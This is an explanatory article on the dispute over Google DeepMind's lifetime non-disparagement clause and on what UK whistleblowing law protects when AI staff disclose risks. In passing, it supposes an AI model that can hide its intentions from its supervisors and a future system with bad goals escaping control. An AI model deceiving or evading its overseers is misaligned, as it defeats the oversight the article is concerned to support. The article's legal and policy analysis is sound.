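# What UK law lets Google DeepMind's London staff disclose about AI risks

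## The dispute over Google DeepMind's lifetime ban on criticism

Google DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence laboratory, has its headquarters in London and builds the company's Gemini models. In the autumn of 2026, some of its UK staff asked Google to remove a non-disparagement clause from their employment contracts. Such a clause forbids a person to criticise a company, even if the criticism is true and reveals no secrets. The disputed clause has no end date, so on its face it binds researchers for life. The staff say it could stop them from warning the public about the risks of the technology they build.

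British law already limits such a clause. Since 1999 a statute has protected workers who report certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger, and it overrides any contract term that would prevent those reports. It does not protect criticism in general. Much of what an AI researcher might want to tell the public could be classed as either a protected report or unprotected criticism.

### Liguori's resignation

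The dispute began with Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who joined Google DeepMind in May 2023 and worked on reducing the electricity wasted in power grids. According to *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026), she knew nothing then about Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion deal from 2021 under which Google and Amazon provide cloud computing to Israeli public bodies. She learned more about it while on maternity leave. When she returned in August 2025, she wrote to her team urging them to act, and a senior manager turned down her request to discuss Nimbus at a team meeting. She then shared news articles in internal channels. She said that those containing the word "genocide" were removed for breaking a rule against "aggressive language". Google has said that its work with Israel is not directed at highly sensitive or classified military workloads.

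In late April 2026 Google signed a contract allowing the Pentagon to use its AI for "any lawful government purpose". Liguori and more than 600 colleagues had petitioned the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, against it. She first criticised the company publicly months before she left, speaking to the press under her own name. The Next Web quotes her telling Bloomberg that management had mainly responded by asking staff to trust leaders to sign good contracts, and that "it's all left very broad".

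*Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the engineer stopped working the day after Google announced the Pentagon deal, using sick leave and holiday. She formally resigned on 20 October. Biddle contrasts her with AI researchers who had quit other jobs because they feared AI might one day turn against humanity, whereas she objected to what Google was already doing. This contrast is slightly overstated, because her resignation letter also called the race to deploy "agentic" AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, a terrible idea in present society. Still, she left because of military contracts, while the colleagues who later took up the clause framed it more broadly, as a question of warning the public about AI.

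Liguori then gave interviews despite the clause. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) reports that she told the BBC she could not, in principle, criticise Google for the rest of her life, and that she had decided to disregard the restriction. She told Breese that she had long been ready to lose her job over her activism, but that the risk of "being sued by Google is different". In Ette Media's *'Public still unaware of Google's complicity'* (2026), she encouraged others to speak out too and distinguished the boundaries people perceive from the real ones. Neither that article nor a later interview with her, published on 1 December, mentions any legal action by Google against her.

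Another engineer at the London office had already brought a related claim against Google, for unlawful dismissal, which the campaign group Foxglove announced in May 2026. Foxglove's *Google facing court for retaliation against Gaza whistleblower* (2026) says the engineer had raised concerns about Google's work for Israel through internal forums, email and flyers. According to a summary of the case by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, the engineer argues that emailing and leafleting colleagues amounted to whistleblowing, and that Google discriminated against a belief that no one should be complicit in war crimes. Google concluded after meetings with a manager that the engineer had resigned. The engineer denies resigning, and Google DeepMind disputes the engineer's account. The claim concerns speech inside the company, and the summaries of it do not mention the non-disparagement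 clause.

### Colleagues check their contracts

After Liguori spoke out, former colleagues in the UK checked their contracts and many found the same restriction, according to Jornal 24 Horas' *Funcionários do Google querem ‘revelar a verdade sobre a IA’* (2026), a Brazilian account. International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) attributes the search to two resignations in October over military work, rather than to Liguori's alone. Dozens of employees discussed the contracts on an internal messaging platform, where some criticised the clause openly and others posted emojis alluding to George Orwell's *1984*.

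The Washington Post made the dispute public on 3 November. According to International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026), the Post based its report on one employment contract, which it had reviewed, and interviews with two current employees, who spoke anonymously because they feared retaliation. Most of the coverage that followed in English, Polish and Portuguese summarises the Post's report, so it adds little evidence. The available evidence consists of the contract, the two employees' accounts, Google's replies and Liguori's own statements. It is enough to establish that the clause exists and that more than one person signed it, since Google has confirmed changing it for new staff. It is weak evidence for any claim about Google DeepMind's UK workforce as a whole.

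### Google's answers

Google has not denied that the clause exists. Its first answer is that it does not use the clause against people who have left. Accounts differ on whether this is an old practice or a new concession. International Business Times reports Google as saying that it "does not enforce" the restriction against former employees. Breese, writing on 6 November, reports that an executive told UK staff that week that the company "will not enforce" it, and treats this as a retreat that Liguori helped to bring about. Both accounts may be true if Google had never sued under the clause but had also never told anyone that it wouldn't. Either way, the assurance does not change the signed contracts, and contract law determines how far a court would hold Google to it.

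Google's second response was to change the contracts it offers new recruits. According to Radar Digital, a spokesperson confirmed to the Post that Google had removed the section extending the ban on criticism beyond the end of employment. On that description, new recruits still may not criticise the company while they work there, so The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* overstates the change when it describes Google as removing the restriction from new contracts.

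Both answers concern people who have left or will leave, so neither helps a researcher who wants to speak in public and keep the job. For current staff, Google points to its internal channels for raising concerns about safety and responsibility. A spokesperson told the Post that the company had "always encouraged an open dialogue" on those subjects. But the two employees told the Post they wanted to reach the public, which they cannot do through internal channels.

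The staff also asked for the clause to be removed from existing contracts. On 5 November, International Business Times UK reported that those contracts remained unchanged. On 1 December, Steinhorn (2026) wrote in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that the company was looking to retroactively amend the lifelong non-disparagement clauses in them, and she credited Liguori's campaign. Her article, which is mainly about a coming union vote at the London office, draws on interviews with Liguori and two anonymous union supporters. It quotes no statement from Google about the amendment and gives no date or draft wording for it. As of 1 December, Google was reportedly still considering the change, so researchers with old contracts still had the original clause.

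### What is known of the clause

Steinhorn writes that Liguori shared her employment agreement when she resigned, but the press accounts paraphrase the clause instead of printing it in full, and their paraphrases differ slightly. In Steinhorn's version, it bars employees from sharing negative opinions about DeepMind for life. In Radar Digital's, it prohibits them from criticising the company publicly, which would not cover a private remark to a friend. It is also unclear whether the clause protects only Google DeepMind or every company in the Google group. The best-supported detail is in Spider's Web's *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026), which reports, based on the contract that the Post saw, that the obligation continues after employment and has no expiry date. "Lifetime" therefore describes a clause with no time limit and may not be a word in the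 contract.

Liguori disputes that the clause should cover what she has been doing. "Criticism is not disparagement," she told Steinhorn. Whether that argument would help her depends on the contract's wording and any definitions it includes. She would have some room to argue that a reasoned objection falls outside a ban on "disparaging" the company, but hardly any if the contract bans "negative" statements.

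It is also unclear from the accounts whether the clause contains an exception for whistleblowing. Many British employment contracts state that nothing in them prevents the worker from making a legally protected disclosure. Such a statement would add little to the worker's legal rights, because the statute applies with or without it. But it would matter a good deal to a researcher reading the contract alone, who would otherwise see only the prohibition.

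Google has also not disclosed how many people the clause binds. In May, Fortune (2026) reported that a union bid would cover around 1,000 staff tied to the London office, and Steinhorn puts the figure at 1,200. The number bound could be higher, because a clause without an end date also binds people who left years ago, or lower, because recent recruits have different terms and some older contracts may never have contained the clause. Liguori also told Steinhorn that, from her own research, no other leading AI laboratory has a clause this restrictive. Steinhorn does not list the contracts Liguori compared.

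### Two kinds of clause and the statute that overrides them

Several press accounts, including The A.V. Club's and Breese's, call the non-disparagement clause an NDA (non-disclosure agreement). That term usually refers to a confidentiality clause, which forbids a person to reveal specified information, such as source code, unpublished test results or the terms of a customer's contract, even if the information makes the company look good. A non-disparagement clause forbids unfavourable statements, whether or not they reveal anything secret.

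Liguori's interview with Ette Media shows how confidentiality and non-disparagement clauses differ in what they cover. She said she was "so disgusted by Google". A ban on criticism is meant to prevent such remarks, but a confidentiality clause could not cover this one because it reveals no secret. She also said that an outside consultancy had warned Google that Nimbus could facilitate human rights violations, and had recommended against providing AI tools. The non-disparagement clause covers this factual claim because it is unfavourable, and a confidentiality clause could cover it too if the advice was still secret. A researcher who leaked an impressive unpublished result would breach confidence without criticising the company.

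Without the non-disparagement clause, staff could give opinions and discuss facts that are already public without having to consider whether this counts as criticism. They still could not publish everything they know, because confidentiality clauses would stay in force. Even where a contract has no confidentiality clause, English courts imply in every employment contract a duty to keep the employer's trade secrets, and that duty continues after the job ends.

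Both kinds of clause are promises, and courts ordinarily enforce contractual promises by awarding damages or ordering the person to stop the breach. But Parliament can make certain promises void, meaning that they have no legal effect. For example, a worker who signs a contract for less than the minimum wage can still claim the difference. A term can also be void in part, in which case a court ignores it where it conflicts with the statute and applies it everywhere else.

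The Employment Rights Act 1996 (the 1996 Act) protects whistleblowers. Its Part IVA, which the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 added, sets out which disclosures are protected. A worker makes a "qualifying disclosure" by disclosing information that tends to show one of the kinds of wrongdoing or danger listed in section 43B, such as a crime, a breach of a legal obligation or a danger to somebody's health or safety. The worker must reasonably believe that the information tends to show this and that disclosing it is in the public interest, but the belief may turn out to be mistaken. A qualifying disclosure becomes a "protected disclosure" if it is made to a recipient allowed by sections 43C to 43H and meets the conditions for that recipient. The conditions for telling a newspaper are much stricter than those for telling the employer. Section 43J voids any part of an agreement between worker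 and employer that purports to prevent the worker from making a protected disclosure. Other sections make it unlawful to dismiss an employee for making one, or to subject a worker to a "detriment", which means harm short of dismissal.

Part IVA applies in the same way whether the contract calls its term a confidentiality clause or a non-disparagement clause. Radar Digital notes that the protection can continue after a worker leaves, but that this does not protect all public criticism. Part IVA protects disclosures of information, not opinions such as Liguori's disgust with Google.

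The 1996 Act's whistleblowing provisions cover England, Wales and Scotland, so they apply to the London office. Northern Ireland has very similar provisions in its own legislation, the Employment Rights (Northern Ireland) Order 1996. Amendments to the 1996 Act do not automatically apply there.

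## What Google, its staff and campaigners for a new law each argue

Google and the staff who oppose its non-disparagement clause both say they want open discussion of AI safety. They disagree about whether that discussion should include the public, and whether a company's promise is as good as a change to the contract. Their dispute also revives a 2024 argument about whether people who work on AI need their own whistleblowing law.

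### Google's case for internal channels

Google has given the press short statements rather than a full argument, but there is a reasonable case behind them. A researcher who finds a dangerous flaw in a model can do more by telling colleagues than by telling a newspaper's readers. Colleagues can see all the evidence, including the parts that would help a rival or a criminal. They can also fix the model, and the company can delay its release. A clause that Google does not enforce arguably doesn't stop former staff from speaking.

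Other former employees have spoken freely, as Liguori did. Kanchwala's *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'* (2026) reports that two more Google DeepMind researchers, Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels, resigned after raising concerns about safety and the pace of development. Chughtai warned that AI progress may be outrunning research on alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Engels said that advanced systems could cause serious harm in five years. If their contracts contained the clause, it did not stop them from speaking. Some warnings about AI are not criticisms of Google. Jornal 24 Horas notes that the head of Google DeepMind himself warned in October of serious incidents involving AI agents.

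But outsiders have no good way to check that the internal channels work. The Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), part of the non-profit's index grading AI companies on safety, found that Google DeepMind had no public whistleblowing policy. OpenAI had one, which set out the violations it covered, how to report them and how the company would protect the person reporting. A private policy may be just as good, but the public would have to rely on Google's account of it.

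The Future of Life Institute's *Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025) refers to repeated conflicts at Google between management and employees who raised ethical or scientific objections. These conflicts probably make Google's channels for raising concerns look worse than they are, because concerns that managers resolve quietly don't reach the news.

Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, gives a more specific example in *Why I left Google DeepMind*. Before Google signed its Pentagon contract, Turner sent a counter-proposal to Demis Hassabis, the laboratory's chief executive. Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff, who, by Turner's account, left it to "wilt unattended" until Google signed. Senior managers had insisted that Google would not sign at all. Turner's complaint is that the proposal never got a proper answer, which is different from its being considered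 and rejected. This is one side's account, and it concerns a military contract, not a technical fault in a model.

### The staff's case for changing the contracts

The staff argue that the public lacks information about AI's risks. "The public wants to know and deserves to know," one of the two anonymous employees told the Washington Post, as quoted in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026). The employee added that people often have no other way to find out about AI's harms and potential harms. On this argument, even a perfect internal channel for reporting risks would not be enough, because the public has an interest in knowing about a risk before the company has decided how to respond.

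The staff also want more than an assurance. Maciej Gajewski points out in Spider's Web that promising not to use a provision is different from deleting it. The difference matters most over a long period, because a researcher who leaves at 30 might want to criticise Google at 50, when different executives may run the company and an assurance one executive gave staff in November 2026 may be forgotten. The researcher would also have far more to lose than Google if the assurance failed. Breese puts the market value of Google's parent company, Alphabet, at around $3.5 trillion, and a lawsuit from a company that size could ruin an individual even if they eventually won.

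Their strongest argument is one an employee made to the Post, as quoted by The A.V. Club: "If it's not enforceable, then the reason is to basically intimidate people." Google's assurance strengthens this argument. If Google wants to keep the option of suing, the assurance gives former staff little protection. If it will never sue, the clause can affect them only by frightening those who do not know about the assurance or do not trust it.

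A more innocent explanation is inertia. Companies reuse old contract templates, and changing the signed contracts of a large workforce takes time. That would fit Steinhorn's report that Google is looking to amend the contracts. The argument is also weaker for current staff, whom the assurance does not cover, because an employer may have an ordinary reason to stop its engineers from insulting its products in public. So the employee's remark is a good argument for deleting the lifetime extension but a weaker one for deleting the whole clause.

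Few people have made the staff's case under their own names. Besides Liguori, the machine-learning researcher Andreas Kirsch wrote in an October post, which Ette Media reproduces, that staff were scared to speak about AI safety and the use of AI in warfare because of their contracts. Others may have stayed silent because they are scared, as Kirsch says, or because few staff care about the clause.

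### The case for protection specific to AI

The argument for special protection grew out of a similar dispute at OpenAI. The Information reports that the company ran into trouble in May 2024 over a policy that made departing employees sign non-disparagement agreements to keep their vested equity (shares they had already earned). OpenAI has since removed the policy. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, credits Daniel Kokotajlo's decision to speak publicly about concerns at OpenAI with helping to start the movement that produced an open letter.

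Thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published that letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, on 4 June 2024. Eleven came from OpenAI. Kokotajlo, Jacob Hilton, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler had left the company, and the other six signed anonymously, four of them while still working there. The remaining two signers were Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there and was the only named signer employed at a leading AI laboratory. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

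The signers argued that AI companies know a great deal about what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work, and have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. Governments could make the companies disclose only a little of this information, and civil society could not make them disclose any. The signers said that until governments oversee the companies effectively, current and former employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account. They considered ordinary whistleblower protections inadequate because these "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. For example, if a company releases a model after tests suggest it can hide its intentions from the people supervising it, and no law forbids the release, an employee has no offence to report.

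They asked companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not make or enforce any agreement that forbids criticism of it over risk-related concerns, and will not punish such criticism by withholding economic benefits that a person has already earned.
2. The company will provide a verifiably anonymous process through which current and former employees can raise these concerns with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
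3. The company will support a culture of open criticism and let current and former employees raise these concerns with the public too, as long as they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
4. The company will not retaliate against people who publicly share risk-related confidential information after other processes have failed.

In the fourth principle, the signers conceded that employees should use an adequate anonymous process, once one exists, before going public. Until then, they wanted employees to remain free to go to the public directly.

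In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders writes that these are "principles, not laws", meant to show how the signers want law and company policy to change. Saunders says they should work without anyone having to trust the company, because "trust is a poor way to relate to any corporation". Saunders also distinguishes trade secrets, which could help another organisation copy a system, from the much larger body of confidential information, which includes internal discussions and details of safety systems that give no competitive advantage. A company could therefore protect its trade secrets and still let staff reveal that it had skipped a safety test.

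The letter's signers and the London staff want different things. The letter's first principle would lift a ban on criticism only for "risk-related concerns", and the signers did not say whether these include a company's military contracts. The London staff want Google to remove the disputed restriction from old contracts, whatever the subject of the criticism. The letter's fourth principle would sometimes allow staff to publish confidential information, but none of the London staff's reported demands includes this.

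In a July 2025 press release, campaigners at the AI Whistleblower Initiative called on AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, which only OpenAI had done. *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies* argues that when internal systems fail, companies miss the chance to fix problems early, employees take needless risks and the public may hear nothing until there is a crisis. It adds that no major AI company, including OpenAI, publishes data on how well its whistleblowing system works. The Information reported that some companies were supportive but that one, which it did not name, sent the campaigners a cease-and-desist letter. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that Anthropic, one of Google's main rivals, was preparing to publish its policy.

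By 2026 the campaigners were also offering advice to legislators. Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, call whistleblower protections "a critical mechanism for surfacing risks", but observe that existing American laws vary greatly in effectiveness. Their recommendations cover which disclosures a law should protect, who should have protection, which channels people may use, what remedies they should get, how employees learn of their rights and what the agencies receiving reports must do. Even a law that listed AI risks well would do little for researchers who didn't know about it, or who reported to an agency where nobody could understand the report.

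Liguori, speaking from inside the industry, similarly told Steinhorn that AI regulation cannot succeed unless workers have the power to speak, because they are the first to see the technology change.

The 1996 Act covers dangers to health or safety as well as illegality, so the letter's claim that whistleblowing law is mostly about illegality fits Britain less well than its wording suggests. Regulation has also changed since 2024, notably with California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models that includes whistleblower protections. A British campaigner therefore has to argue more narrowly that some serious AI risks are too uncertain or too diffuse for the existing categories, or that the existing remedies are too weak.

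### The case for confidentiality and one general law

AI laboratories have secrets worth protecting. A competitor that learned how Google trains a model could save years of work, and no court order could remove that knowledge. Google has used similar reasoning to defend noncompete clauses, which stop people from joining a rival for a time after they leave. In a statement carried by Windows Central's *Google DeepMind AI staff reportedly tied to aggressive noncompete clause*, the company cited "the sensitive nature of our work" and its "legitimate interests". Noncompetes are not the contract term in dispute here, but the same interests would justify a confidentiality clause.

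Some information is dangerous whoever owns it. For example, a researcher who wants to warn that a model gives useful advice on making a pathogen could prove it by publishing the model's answers, but that would give everyone the advice. The Right to Warn signers accepted much of this, agreeing that people raising concerns should not release confidential information unnecessarily.

None of this justifies a ban on criticism that reveals no secret. A defender of Google's clause could draw part of an argument for such a ban from Gajewski, who writes that criticising an employer does not make an employee an impartial judge, and that the employee may misjudge a risk or lack the wider business context. For example, an engineer might see an alarming result from an early version of a model and never learn that another team fixed the problem before release. Google might then be unable to correct the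 engineer's account without revealing how the fix works. Transformer notes that companies sometimes dispute whether a source is a whistleblower or merely a disgruntled employee. A source can be both, and a disgruntled employee's warning can still be true.

Warnings can be mistaken, which is a good reason for readers to be cautious and for Google to reply. It is a much weaker reason for a lifetime ban, which also suppresses accurate warnings, and Gajewski does not defend the clause. Companies misjudge risks too, and defamation law already gives them a remedy against some false and damaging statements.

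Someone could accept the argument for a general law and still want Google's clause removed. Parliament chose a general law in 1998, so the same rules protect a nurse, a bank clerk and an AI engineer. Workers do not have to prove that their employer's model is advanced enough to fall under a special statute, or that the statute lists their job. Judges also interpret the same words across many industries, so a ruling about a hospital can help someone at an AI laboratory.

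The United States has many separate whistleblowing statutes, and a person may not be covered by any of them. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), a man had lost his job after reporting suspected securities law violations to senior management. The US Supreme Court ruled that the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law, did not protect him because Congress had defined a whistleblower in the Act as someone who reports to the financial regulator.

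Such gaps are most serious when a special law replaces a general one. Parliament could instead add AI-specific protections to the 1996 Act and keep the existing ones, which would still cover a researcher who fell outside the new rules. Critics could still object that this would complicate the law, and a biologist who warned about a dangerous laboratory might reasonably ask why an AI engineer deserved better protection.

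### Where they disagree

The campaigners' case depends heavily on what counts as protected information under the 1996 Act. If the Act already covers most warnings about dangerous models, Britain has less need for a new law listing AI risks. It is hardest to tell whether the Act applies when a researcher fears a future catastrophe but cannot point to a present danger or a broken rule.

The Right to Warn signers take a position between Google's and its staff's on who may be told. They would have employees start with an anonymous process if an adequate one existed.

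Neither Google nor the employee quoted in the Post has said which kinds of criticism a court would still restrain under the clause. The employee said "if it's not enforceable", and Google has spoken only of what it chooses to enforce.

Whether the protection works is partly a question of fact. Jornal 24 Horas reports that researchers fear a lawsuit from Google even though British law protects whistleblowers. They may be overestimating the danger, or they may recognise that a legal right is of limited use if proving it takes years and a lot of money.

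The answers help show whether a special law would work better. If the main problem is that the 1996 Act leaves out certain AI risks, Parliament could add them to the Act. If the problem is slow tribunals, weak remedies or regulators without the right expertise, it also affects workers in other fields, such as nurses, and a law for AI staff alone would not help them.

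## Which AI risk concerns count as protected information

Section 43B of the *Employment Rights Act 1996* does not mention AI. A researcher who wants its protection has to fit a concern about AI into a definition that dates mostly from 1998 and applies to every kind of workplace. Section 43B lists seven things that the information may tend to show:

- a criminal offence
- a person's failure to comply with a legal obligation
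- a miscarriage of justice
- danger to the health or safety of any individual
- damage to the environment
- sexual harassment
- deliberate concealment of information about one of the other six

Any of these may lie in the past, the present or the future, but a future one has to be "likely".

Section 23 of the 2025 Act added sexual harassment to the list when it came into force on 6 April 2026, as the law firm Weightmans (2026) notes. Before then, according to a government factsheet, *Employment Rights Act 2025*, a worker who reported sexual harassment had to argue that it also fell into an existing category, such as danger to health and safety. People who report AI risks still have to argue that their concerns fall into one of the listed categories.

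Most staff concerns about AI risks fit best under danger to health or safety, or breach of a legal obligation. The other categories apply more narrowly. If a company sold the police a face-recognition tool that it knew was unreliable, an engineer might report a likely miscarriage of justice. Concealment would cover a company that hides test results, but only if the results tend to show something that falls under one of the other categories.

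The danger category does not require anyone to have broken a law. Judges often use "wrongdoing" as shorthand for the whole list, but the Court of Appeal acknowledged in a footnote to *Chesterton Global Ltd & Anor v Nurmohamed & Anor* (2017) that the word is not quite accurate, because a matter on the list might arise without anyone being at fault. A disclosure about a dangerous model can therefore qualify even if the laboratory that built it obeyed every law.

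### Information and bare allegations

The leading case on what counts as information is the Court of Appeal's *Kilraine v London Borough of Wandsworth* (2018). Karen Kilraine managed education projects for a London council. In December 2009 she wrote a letter complaining of "numerous incidents of inappropriate behaviour towards me, including repeated sidelining". In June 2010 she emailed a human resources officer to say that her line manager had not supported her when she raised a concern about children's safety at a school. The council suspended her while it investigated whether she had made unfounded allegations against colleagues, and later made her redundant. She claimed the council had treated her badly because of her disclosures. An employment tribunal, which hears such claims first, struck out this part of her case because it thought the letter and the email contained only allegations,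 not information.

The Court of Appeal held that the tribunal was wrong to treat allegations and information as separate categories, since a statement can be both. The statement needs "sufficient factual content and specificity" to be capable of tending to show something on the list. Kilraine still lost, partly because her letter was too vague. Her email contained enough facts, but a manager's unhelpfulness at one meeting did not tend to show that the council had breached its legal duty to make general arrangements for protecting children.

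The judges discussed a hospital worker who tells a manager, "You are not complying with Health and Safety requirements." That is too general on its own. It would be enough for the worker to say that nobody has cleaned the wards for two weeks and that there were needles lying around yesterday. The general accusation would also be enough if the worker pointed at the needles while making it and later explained this context to the tribunal.

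"Google is reckless about safety" resembles a general accusation. "The team tested an earlier version of the model and did not repeat the tests before release" is specific enough to count as information. A short message such as "we can't release this" might also qualify if a researcher sent it in reply to a test report that everyone in the conversation had read.

Researchers with confidentiality clauses who want to warn the public without revealing secrets will tend to leave out names, dates and results. That makes a breach of confidence less likely, but it also makes the warning less likely to count as information under section 43B.

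### A reasonable belief may be mistaken

A worker does not have to be right for a disclosure to be protected, as the Court of Appeal held in *Babula v Waltham Forest College* (2007). Babula, an American lecturer, had taken over a business course in London. His students told him that his predecessor had spent lessons teaching religion, divided the class into Muslims and non-Muslims, and said he wished for an attack like September 11 in London. Babula believed that his predecessor had committed the crime of inciting racial hatred, so he reported this to the CIA and the FBI and told the college he had done so. A tribunal had struck out Babula's claim because it decided that his predecessor had at worst incited religious hatred, which was not then a crime.

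The tribunal was following an earlier appeal decision, *Kraus v Penna*, under which a worker could not rely on a legal duty that did not exist. The Court of Appeal rejected that rule and sent Babula's case back for rehearing. The director of the whistleblowing charity Public Concern at Work said that the old rule, taken seriously, would have forced employees to get legal advice before blowing the whistle (Law Gazette, 2007). An AI researcher who misreads a complicated regulation can therefore still make a qualifying disclosure, as long as the misreading is reasonable.

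A tribunal asks whether the worker held the belief and then whether it was reasonable. The truth of the allegation also counts, and according to an earlier ruling quoted in *Babula*, it matters more when the worker claims to have seen the events directly. A researcher who misreports a test she ran herself would have more trouble than one who accurately passes on what a trusted colleague told her. Tribunals also consider expertise, so they may expect an AI researcher to notice flaws in a test that a receptionist would miss. Experts can still fail to show that their belief was reasonable. In the Employment Appeal Tribunal case *William v Lewisham and Greenwich NHS Trust* (2024), Dr Therese William failed to overturn a finding that she had no reasonable basis for believing that her disclosures tended to show a danger to health or safety.

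Another ruling quoted in *Babula* suggests that an engineer who sees an alarming early result and never learns that another team fixed the problem would still have protection. The appeal tribunal thought it would undermine the law to expect workers to anticipate every defence an employer might have that was "not immediately apparent to the employee". The same reasoning should apply to a technical fix that the engineer had no way of knowing about, but it would not help an engineer who knew about the fix.

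In the legal-obligation category, the worker may be wrong about the law but must have had some legal duty in mind when making the disclosure. Kilraine's email also failed for this reason, because her lawyer only came up with a duty later. A researcher who thinks the company is breaking a law would be wise to name or at least describe that law in the original message.

### How probable "likely" has to be

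Many warnings about AI concern harms that have not happened and may never happen. The main obstacle to protecting them is *Kraus v Penna*. Edwards's *Public interest disclosures* recounts that Kraus, a consultant engaged to help a company with a reorganisation, warned one of its directors that the planned redundancies could breach employment law. The company soon dispensed with him, citing his appearance, demeanour and lack of enthusiasm, but he claimed that the real reason was his warning. The Employment Appeal Tribunal held that "likely" requires more than a possibility or a risk and means "more probable than not". Kraus had warned only of a breach that might happen, depending on what the company did next.

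*Babula* overruled *Kraus* on mistaken beliefs. But the appeal in *Babula* was about the words "reasonable belief", and tribunals still cite *Kraus* on the meaning of "likely".

Suppose a researcher thinks that a model, once released, has a 2% chance of helping someone kill a million people. The expected number of deaths is 20,000, which most people would consider a strong reason to speak. But if "likely" refers to the deaths, the disclosure does not qualify for protection, because there is a 98% chance that they will not happen.

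The wording of the danger category supports a different reading. The test is whether somebody's health or safety "is likely to be endangered", so only the danger has to be probable, and danger means a chance of harm. A drunk driver endangers pedestrians on every journey, though most journeys injure nobody. Similarly, a company that will probably release the model will probably endanger people, even if a massacre remains improbable. *Kraus* does not rule out this reading, because it concerned a breach of the law, which either happens or does not.

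The law's history also supports this reading. Lewis Silkin (2026), a law firm, traces the legislation to scandals and disasters of the 1980s and 1990s, in which staff often knew of serious irregularities but were afraid to speak up. Such accidents are improbable on any given day, so a law that protected workers only once a disaster was more likely than not would protect them too late.

A researcher could challenge *Kraus* more directly by arguing that "likely" has a looser meaning. The House of Lords decided in 2009 that "likely" means "could well happen" in disability discrimination law, and the Court of Appeal could adopt a similar meaning for section 43B. That would help a researcher who put the chance of disaster at 30%, but probably not one who put it at 2%.

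Another route is to rely on a legal duty that is itself about risk. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers, so far as is reasonably practicable, to avoid exposing the public to risks to their health or safety. In 1993 the Court of Appeal upheld the Science Museum's conviction over bacteria in its cooling towers, although prosecutors had not proved that anyone breathed them in. Under such a duty, carelessness about a small risk is already a breach, so nobody has to predict whether harm will follow. It is unclear whether a court would apply the duty to the release of an AI model.

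So a small chance of an enormous harm can probably still meet the "likely" requirement when the researcher can identify a particular model and people whom it will probably put at risk. The requirement is harder to meet when a warning depends on a series of uncertain events. If a laboratory might train a more capable system next year, and that system might have bad goals and might escape control, then even the danger may be less likely than not. Kraus was in a similar position, since he too was warning about what might follow from decisions the company had not yet made.

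### The public interest

Parliament added the public interest requirement in 2013. Before then, a worker could claim whistleblower protection for complaining that an employer had broken the worker's own contract. The Court of Appeal first considered the new wording in *Chesterton*. Mohamed Nurmohamed ran the Mayfair office of a London estate agent, Chestertons, which began to tie commission to profits in 2013. He studied the internal accounts and told a director that someone was manipulating them in the shareholders' favour. He believed the company had misstated between £2 million and £3 million of costs and liabilities, which reduced the earnings of more than 100 senior managers. Chestertons dismissed him that October.

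The tribunal found that Nurmohamed was most concerned about his own income but also had the other managers in mind. He won, and the Court of Appeal upheld the decision. The court declined to define the public interest, but suggested that tribunals consider how many people the disclosure serves, how important their interests are and how badly the wrongdoing affects them, whether the wrongdoing was deliberate, and who the alleged wrongdoer is. Wrongdoing by a large or prominent organisation is more likely to be of public interest.

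On these factors, a serious AI risk at Google should pass easily, because it could affect millions of people and Google is a very prominent company. A tribunal also has to accept that people may reasonably disagree about what is in the public interest, and it should not replace the worker's view with its own. The worker may even defend a belief that the disclosure is in the public interest with reasons he thought of only afterwards, so this test is more lenient than the rule about having a legal duty in mind.

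The public interest does not have to be a worker's main reason for speaking. Since 2013, a worker can also win a claim without having acted in good faith, though a tribunal can reduce the compensation by up to 25% for bad faith. A researcher who dislikes Google's management, or opposes its military contracts on political grounds, can therefore make a qualifying disclosure about a dangerous model. The public interest requirement is more likely to defeat a private grievance, such as a complaint that a manager took a researcher's name off a paper.

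### Breaches of foreign law

Under section 43B(2), a disclosure can qualify wherever the failure happens and whichever country's law applies to it. This matters because the most detailed laws on advanced AI come from California and the European Union. Google DeepMind's London staff could therefore make a qualifying disclosure about a breach of California's SB 53 or the EU's AI Act.

The legal-obligation category also refers to "a person" who fails to comply, who need not be the worker's employer. If SB 53 places a duty on Google's American company but not on the British business that employs the researcher, the researcher can still report a breach.

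Combined with *Babula*, this means that an employment tribunal in London would ask whether the researcher reasonably believed that the information tended to show a violation of a Californian statute. It would not have to decide whether Google had actually violated the statute. The question of reasonable belief is much easier for a British judge to answer, and for a researcher who is not an American lawyer. The researcher would still be claiming protection under the 1996 Act, not Californian law, and would have to meet the Act's other conditions.

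### When disclosing is a crime

Under section 43B(3), a disclosure does not qualify if the worker commits an offence by making it. Breaking a confidentiality clause does not trigger this exclusion, because a breach of contract is not a crime. Leaking a trade secret is not ordinarily a crime in Britain either, though disclosing one to help a foreign government can be.

The exclusion has most effect on classified work. The Official Secrets Act 1989 applies to government contractors and civil servants. A researcher on a British defence contract who made a damaging disclosure of defence information without authority would commit an offence, and the 1989 Act has no public interest defence. The researcher would then lose the protection of the 1996 Act, however serious the danger. Whether the disclosure is a crime can depend on who receives it, so an authorised report inside the project might still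 qualify even if the same report to a newspaper would not.

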